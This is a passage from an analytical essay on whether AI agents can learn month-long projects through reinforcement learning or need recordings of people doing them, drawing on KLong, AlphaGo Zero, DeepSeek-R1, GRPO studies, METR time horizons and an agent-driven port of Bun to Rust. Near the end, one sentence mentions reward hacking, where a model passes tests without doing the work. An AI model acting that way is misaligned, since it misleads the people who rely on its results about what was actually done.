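The researchers then used reinforcement learning. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. They also cut these attempts into pieces, and the judge scored each piece separately. It is a general problem in reinforcement learning that such scores may not credit the right decision. Because all the attempts reached the time limit at once, thousands of requests went to the judge together and the chips running the agents sat idle. The researchers fixed this by starting some of the next round's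 attempts early and carrying over any that were unfinished.

| Model | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| With split trajectories | 55.92 |
| Then reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| 6-hour limit (the final KLong) | 62.59 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the teacher | 69.75 |

Training on split trajectories lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns over 1.5 hours to 733 turns over 8.9 hours. This is the best published evidence that a model can learn to keep working far beyond its context window without training on a whole trajectory. But the 17-point gain reflects thousands of new examples from a stronger model as well as the splitting method. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version on only the first piece of each trajectory, which would have shown how much the later pieces added.

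The gain from reinforcement learning is less certain. The final model beat the version without reinforcement learning on 14 of the 20 papers and did worse on the other six. Single results are noisy: on one paper, the score fell from 42.6 to 1.3 after the first stage, then rose to 35.8. Gains outside research papers were small: from 304 to 314 of 500 software repairs, from 7 to 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 of 300 security tasks. Both models in these comparisons had trained on split trajectories, so the figures don't measure how splitting affected other work.

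KLong's 733 turns are also only 15% to 37% of the 2,000 to 5,000 actions estimated for a month. The agent had its complete instructions in the paper from the start, and no user asked for anything new partway through.

### What splitting and summarising lose

KLong's fixed opening preserves the assignment but not the agent's decisions. If a decision falls in one piece and its consequence in another, the student never sees them together. In the weather-station project, one piece might show the engineer choosing time slices on day 10 and another her struggling to restore the output order on day 14. The second piece would include the slices but not her reasons for choosing them.

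Overlapping the pieces guarantees that a decision and its consequence share a piece only if they are no further apart than the length of the overlap. At 1.5 to 3.7 million tokens a month, four working days take 300,000 to 740,000 tokens, so million-token pieces that overlap by 740,000 would always keep day 10 and day 14 together. The 3.7-million-token record would become 12 pieces, and the model would train on more than three times as many tokens as the record contains. At 10 million tokens a month, four days take two million, and no million-token piece could hold both days.

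Summaries instead shorten the distance between related parts of a record. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes training models to write a summary after each block of reasoning and then continue without access to the block. This keeps earlier conclusions nearby, but the model has to decide what matters before it knows what will happen. The engineer's summary on day 10 would probably include the speed of the database and the decision to use slices, but it would hardly mention the order of the output, which nobody had complained about yet.

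An agent can also keep notes in files outside its context window and reread them. Notes can hold dates and reasons, so they could preserve the link between day 10 and day 14 if the agent wrote down the reason and knows when to look for it. DeepSeek's models normally discard their earlier reasoning when a user sends a new message, but they now keep it in agent work, which helps retain the reasons for their decisions.

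### How people manage

People run projects for years with a working memory that holds only a handful of items at once. They rely on notebooks, tickets and colleagues, so nobody needs to keep a whole month of work in mind. The essay on *AI 2027* accepts this but argues that models would still need training data to learn when to store and retrieve information.

An agent that opens its notes in a new session remembers nothing else about the project, because its parameters don't change while it works. It therefore needs much fuller notes than a person, who also remembers the work, and human notebooks may be poor examples of what it should write.

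### What one pass over a record would cost

The step times that Fan and colleagues measured rise almost linearly, by about 0.03 seconds per extra thousand tokens. If the trend continued to 10 million tokens, each step would take about 300 seconds. At 8,000 tokens per chip, a single record of that length would occupy about 1,200 chips, so one pass over it would take roughly 100 chip-hours, or $500 at $5 per chip-hour. Reading the same record in 8,000-token pieces would cost about $9.

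This extrapolation goes ten times beyond the longest measurement, and communication between chips could make the real figure several times higher, though it would still be well below the $25,000 that the record cost to make. A longer record is therefore more expensive to train on, but length sets no hard limit, and the cost is modest for a record that keeps only text and commands. What to record matters more than the hardware, since leaving out the screen and most of the skimmed output brings a month close to lengths that DeepSeek already uses.

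It is less clear that training on full-length records is worthwhile. A thousand records of 10 million tokens each would fill only about 106 of DeepSeek's largest training steps, giving a model very little practice at connecting decisions with their consequences weeks later. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on whole records and another on the same records cut into pieces, then testing both on projects where an early choice causes problems later. Nobody has published such a comparison.

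## Does reinforcement learning make human project records unnecessary?

If a model could learn to run long projects by practising them, developers would not need records of people doing them. Reinforcement learning requires tasks and graders, but not demonstrations of the work. A model practising on the weather-station project could build the slow database itself, get a low score and try something else next time.

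Practice also puts the model in situations created by its own mistakes, which a recording of a skilled engineer does not do. It can lead the model to methods that no person has used.

### Go, StarCraft and maths

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known argument for training by practice rather than on human records. AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, used no human games, and beat that version 100–0 after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play. DeepMind also trained a copy of the network on human games only. The copy was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network played better within a day.

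AlphaGo Zero did not learn from wins and losses alone. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and training pushed the network towards the moves that this search favoured. Leaving out a small penalty on the network's size, training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's forecast of it, π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move. The first term depends on one result per game. The second corrects the network at every move, much as a human demonstration would. This works because a computer can simulate play from a Go position exactly and then undo the moves. The weather-station engineer can't test a database design through to the end of the month 1,600 times before she commits to it.

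StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map, was harder. It offers about 10^26 possible actions at each step, so random play almost never produces a sensible plan. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human replays, which alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. By practicing against other versions of itself, it surpassed 99.8% of them in 2019. DeepMind still rewarded the agents for staying close to human strategies during this practice, and agents that trained without human data did far worse.

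In the same year, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without human replays and beat the world champions in games of around 20,000 moves, so length alone was not the obstacle. Training took about 45,000 years of simulated play, and the designers rewarded winning as well as intermediate achievements such as earning gold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the same comparison with language models in January 2025. It took a pretrained model and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without showing it worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US maths competition, up from 15.6%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand worked examples, many of them drafted by models and edited by people. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, and its rating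 on the programming site Codeforces was 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero. R1 also went through other training stages, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the examples.

| System | Starting point | Human demonstrations | Cost of another attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Random network | None | Seconds of computing per move | Win or loss, plus search at every move |
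| AlphaStar | Random network | 971,000 replays | A simulated game | Win or loss, plus rewards for human-like play |
| OpenAI Five | Random network | None | A simulated game | Win or loss, plus hand-picked achievements |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Pretrained model | None after pretraining | Several thousand tokens | Right or wrong answer |
| Month-long project | Pretrained model | Few | 1.5 to 3.7 million tokens, and often a real user | Clear for some parts |

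R1-Zero looks like the closest match, since it is also a language model, but pretraining gave it a large head start. Its pretraining data included a great many worked maths solutions, and it solved 15.6% of problems before any reinforcement learning, so there were plenty of successes to reinforce. The web contains far fewer worked examples of month-long projects.

### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail score carries very little information. If attempts pass with probability p, the average score is worth

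H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. H reaches its maximum of one bit when half the attempts pass. At a 2% pass rate it is about 0.14 bits, because the result is nearly always the failure that everyone expected.

In September 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used this to argue that reinforcement learning is far less efficient than pretraining. He estimated that a model gains about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining, but less than 0.0001 bits per token when it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before getting a score. For tasks at the limit of METR's measurements at the time, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which would make reinforcement learning roughly a million times less informative than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

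Reinforcement learning would yield even less information per token on a month-long project. Eighty attempts at a 2% pass rate yield about 11 bits from 120 to 300 million tokens of work. One human record of the project would hold around a million bits at Ord's rate, counting only the 200,000 to 500,000 tokens of commands and edits.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning still works so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, though these generalise less than what models learn in pretraining. On this account, models improve at the maths and coding that companies train them on, with fewer unexpected gains in other areas. If he is right, training on software projects won't do much to help a model run a clinical trial.

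The calculation gives a ceiling, and Ord lists some reasons to discount it. Partial scores carry more than one bit, and some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a project failed is more useful than learning which synonym an engineer chose in an email. Another objection is that the count covers only information from outside. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so a powerful enough program could work out perfect play without seeing any results. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million game results amount to at most 0.6 megabytes, and most of its skill came from computing on the rules.

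That objection holds for some parts of a project but not others. A model might work out by reasoning or a quick test that a disk database will be six times slower, but it cannot work out by reasoning that a particular user needs the output in its old order.

### More attempts, or more scores per attempt

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, argues that too few attempts caused a training problem that developers have blamed on pass-or-fail scoring. GRPO, a common training method, compares a group of attempts at the same task, so it learns only from groups that contain both passes and failures. For a task with a 5% pass rate, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain both, compared with 81% of groups of 32. A lone success among 32 attempts gets about 31 times the weight of each failure, so one lucky attempt can dominate what the model learns from that group.

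The Alibaba team used larger groups and kept the hardest tasks. It also added a light penalty against drift, because a model that trains repeatedly on the same small pool of tasks can gradually stop trying anything new. The team tested this approach on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python over dozens of turns to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps. With pass-or-fail scores and no demonstrations of the tasks, a 14-billion-parameter model gained more than 50 points and completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks. The same approach raised a smaller model's score on software repairs by 16.6 points. Some of the AppWorld gain came from allowing more turns during the test. Alibaba had also already trained the model to reason and follow instructions.

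This is good evidence that a model can learn through practice to complete tasks that take dozens of turns. A month-long project would take 2,000 to 5,000 actions. Under the paper's rule for sizing groups, a task with a 2% pass rate needs about 80 attempts for an 80% chance of a group with both successes and failures. Those attempts would use the 120 to 300 million tokens mentioned above, for a single task in a single training step.

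Other researchers score the parts of an attempt instead. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small model practised household chores in a text simulation. Between 39% and 47% of its attempts got partway but scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring, the same as complete failures. Fewer than 27% fully succeeded, so the paper counts more than 73% as wasted. That slightly overstates the waste, because a failed attempt still counts against the steps it contains if another attempt in its group succeeds. Rewarding milestones raised the share of useful attempts from 23.7% to 82.0%. The relative advantage over GRPO grew with task length, from 26.2% to 73.6%.

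*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) proves that when only the final result earns a reward, the useful signal in each update shrinks exponentially, relative to the noise, as tasks get longer. The signal can grow instead if each turn earns a reward for reaching a known intermediate point.

Suppose an agent passes each stage of a project 70% of the time. Its average score divided by the standard deviation is a rough guide to the strength of the training signal. When only complete success counts, this ratio is 0.45 for a five-stage project and 0.03 for a twenty-stage one. When the score is the number of stages passed, and one failure doesn't prevent later successes, the ratio rises from 3.4 for five stages to 6.8 for twenty.

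Someone has to identify the intermediate points, which in these experiments came from the structure of the puzzles. For a month of engineering, the obvious source is a record of how people did something similar, so practice could make project records more useful rather than redundant. For example, a record of the weather-station project would give developers reason to reward an agent for measuring memory use before it rewrites anything.

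### Does practice create skills or sharpen them?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether it lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They gave models many attempts at the same maths, coding and visual problems, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models better at choosing solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

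If Yue and colleagues' finding holds generally, the skills for running a month-long project have to come from pretraining or demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can only make them more reliable.

Later findings are mixed. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with a calculator program. On 30 competition problems, GRPO raised its average score from 55.8% to 58.3%, but the number of problems it solved at least once in four attempts fell from 26 to 23, the pattern Yue and colleagues described. Zheng and colleagues then used evolution strategies, which make random changes to the model's parameters and move towards those that score well. The average rose to 70.8%, and the model solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once. With so few problems, the difference between 26 and 29 could be luck, but it suggests that whether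 training narrows the range of problems a model can solve depends partly on the method.

The Alibaba team claims that its model's range of abilities grew. Nvidia researchers made a similar claim in 2025 after training a small model for much longer than usual. They reported that it solved puzzles the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

*h1* (2025) reached a similar result by joining easy maths problems into chains, where each answer feeds into the next problem, and lengthening the chains during training. The paper accepts that the base model limits the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning, but reports that this curriculum produced new skills, with an advantage that remains when each model gets 128 attempts. Its mathematical model separates the ability to do a single step from the ability to do it correctly late in a long chain. It assumes that practising short chains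 improves the first ability at every length, but the second only up to the length practised. If that holds for projects, a curriculum must eventually include month-long tasks, whatever length it starts at.

Nobody has run Yue and colleagues' test on month-long work. A hundred attempts at one project would take up to 370 million tokens, and someone would have to grade every attempt.

### When only the number of steps changes

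Long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so it is hard to tell whether length itself causes trouble. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which was accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They built sets of tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning, which differed only in how many actions a full solution takes. The tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and finding things on websites. In Sudoku, leaving more cells empty adds steps without changing the rules.

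Increasing the number of steps alone made training severely unstable. With more steps, a model was less likely to find a complete solution by chance, and it was harder to work out which earlier actions had led to success or failure. Letting the model use larger actions that bundle several steps made training steadier and raised performance, as did breaking the goal into subgoals. Both changes reduced the number of decisions the model made before it was scored.

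Models trained on the shortened tasks could often solve longer versions without further training, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an unsigned summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and lengthening the tasks again during training eventually made it collapse.

Zheng and colleagues separately ran a similar Sudoku test and published the scores. Their agent filled at most one cell per action and received a score only at the end.

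| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going at each step. With 15 cells and one score at the end, the second model never learned to make useful estimates, and the agent ended up worse than it began. GRPO still quadrupled the untrained agent's score. The test used only 32 puzzles at each length, and evolution strategies beat GRPO at 15 cells by four puzzles.

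Zheng and colleagues show that the noise in ordinary reinforcement learning grows in proportion to the number of steps if the steps are roughly independent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey on assigning credit to individual actions, warns against treating this as a general law, because the noise also depends on how the actions relate to each other. Results from a Sudoku task with fifteen moves therefore can't be used to predict what happens after 5,000 actions.

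The ICML study found that practising directly on long tasks goes badly, which weakens the hope that a developer could do without project records by simply setting month-long tasks. But if practice on short tasks carries over to long ones, a developer may not need long examples of any kind, human or otherwise. *Reasoning Cache*, another ICML paper, supports this second point. By summarising its reasoning as it went, a model that practised on short problems kept improving at lengths about ten times those it had trained on.

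Other results are less encouraging. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned to imitate correct solutions to four-step tasks until it solved all of them, but it then solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. To test whether early mistakes caused the failures, the researchers put the agent back on the correct path before each step. Even so, its choices after the fourth step were right 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks. Training the model on tasks of the target length changed the result.

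The results probably differ because the tasks require the agent to keep track of different things, though the studies also used different training methods. A half-filled Sudoku grid shows everything needed for the next move, so the fifteenth move is much like the first. In the other experiment, the agent has to use results that accumulate from earlier steps. The weather-station project is like the second task, because on day 15 the engineer has to take account of the slices from day 10 to restore the output order.

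### Sixteen times longer in fifteen months

METR's time horizon estimates rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in about 15 months. The number of public records of 16-hour tasks didn't grow 16-fold in that time, so practice through reinforcement learning is a possible explanation.

Company disclosures suggest that the use of reinforcement learning grew, but they don't show how much of the models' improvement came from it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with more than ten times the computing it had previously used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, but that stage also includes fine-tuning on examples, some of which people wrote. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists its sources of training data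 as public web pages, private data from other companies, paid contractors, users who gave permission, and data Anthropic generated itself. It doesn't give the share from each source or indicate whether any of the contractors' work lasted for days.

Published recipes usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning. KLong and SWE-Master were both fine-tuned on trajectories from a stronger AI model before reinforcement learning, and SWE-Master gained far more from the fine-tuning. If a strong model's trajectories can train the next model, human demonstrations may be needed only for the first models, or not at all.

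The length of task an agent can finish also depends on the software that manages its tools, notes and retries. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that this software is often the limiting factor. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better setup. METR's figures can therefore rise without any change in training data.

To separate these causes, a company would have to train several versions of one model, each leaving out a different ingredient, and publish their time horizons. Academic researchers are running smaller experiments. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes training models from scratch in an artificial environment, because existing models were trained on opaque internet data, which makes it hard to tell where they learned to plan.

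The trend rules out the strongest form of the shortage argument, that agents can't complete tasks longer than a few hours without a large public stock of records of such tasks. But companies could have bought these records privately, since a thousand 16-hour recordings at $150 an hour would cost only $2.4 million.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In July 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A programmer writing 500 careful lines a day would need 1,071 working days, more than four years, to write that much.

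Measured in time, the agents' rewrite of Bun is far beyond METR's month, and no archive holds a record of a person doing it alone in one go. It is probably the best case against the idea that agents need to see long projects before they can carry them out. But Bun already existed, mostly in another language, Zig. For every part of the new program, the agents had a working version that showed what it should do, and they could run both and compare the results. Bun's developers had already spent years deciding what the program should include and abandoning designs that didn't work, and the agents could take nearly all of those decisions from the finished program.

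Much of a port also divides into short tasks, because translating one file often depends only on the files it uses, and METR doesn't count a long list of short problems as a long task. The kind of surprises that stretched the weather-station project from day 10 to day 17 mostly don't arise in a port, because users of the old program have already complained about them. The engineer's part is harder to assess. Knowing how often the engineer stepped in, and over what, would show whether the agents managed the project or mainly wrote the code.

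### Projects that practice could teach

Bun suggests, as a rough test, that practice might be enough for a project that takes few resources to repeat, has a result a computer can check, and depends little on anything outside the computer.

| Kind of project | Could practice be enough? | What human records would still add |
|---|---|---|
| Porting a program that has good tests | Probably | Little |
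| Making a program faster | Probably, if the speed tests reflect real use | Ideas for what to try first |
| Proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check | Quite possibly, and slowly if proofs are rare | Useful intermediate steps |
| Reproducing published experiments | Partly, since each attempt can take hours | Which details papers leave out |
| Building a new product | Only for the programming | What users ask for, and when teams changed direction |
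| Choosing a research direction | Doubtful, because the verdict may take years | Why people dropped a promising idea |
| Running a clinical trial | No, because it can't be repeated cheaply or safely | Almost everything |

For projects in the upper rows, a developer would probably do better to spend money on tasks and graders than on recordings. Reinforcement learning can go wrong there too, as when a model passes the tests without doing the work, but more recordings wouldn't fix that.

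Reinforcement learning is hard to start in the lower rows because, at a pass rate close to zero, even very large groups of attempts contain no success to learn from, and a simulated user only asks for what its designers thought of. AlphaStar overcame the first problem by imitating people before it practised. A similar approach to project work might need far fewer examples, because a model has already learned about databases and deadlines in pretraining. DeepSeek needed only several thousand worked examples to make R1's reasoning readable, but those were maths and coding solutions that took minutes to read. The number of month-long records needed to teach a model judgment is unknown, and it can't be found through practice on projects with checkable endings.
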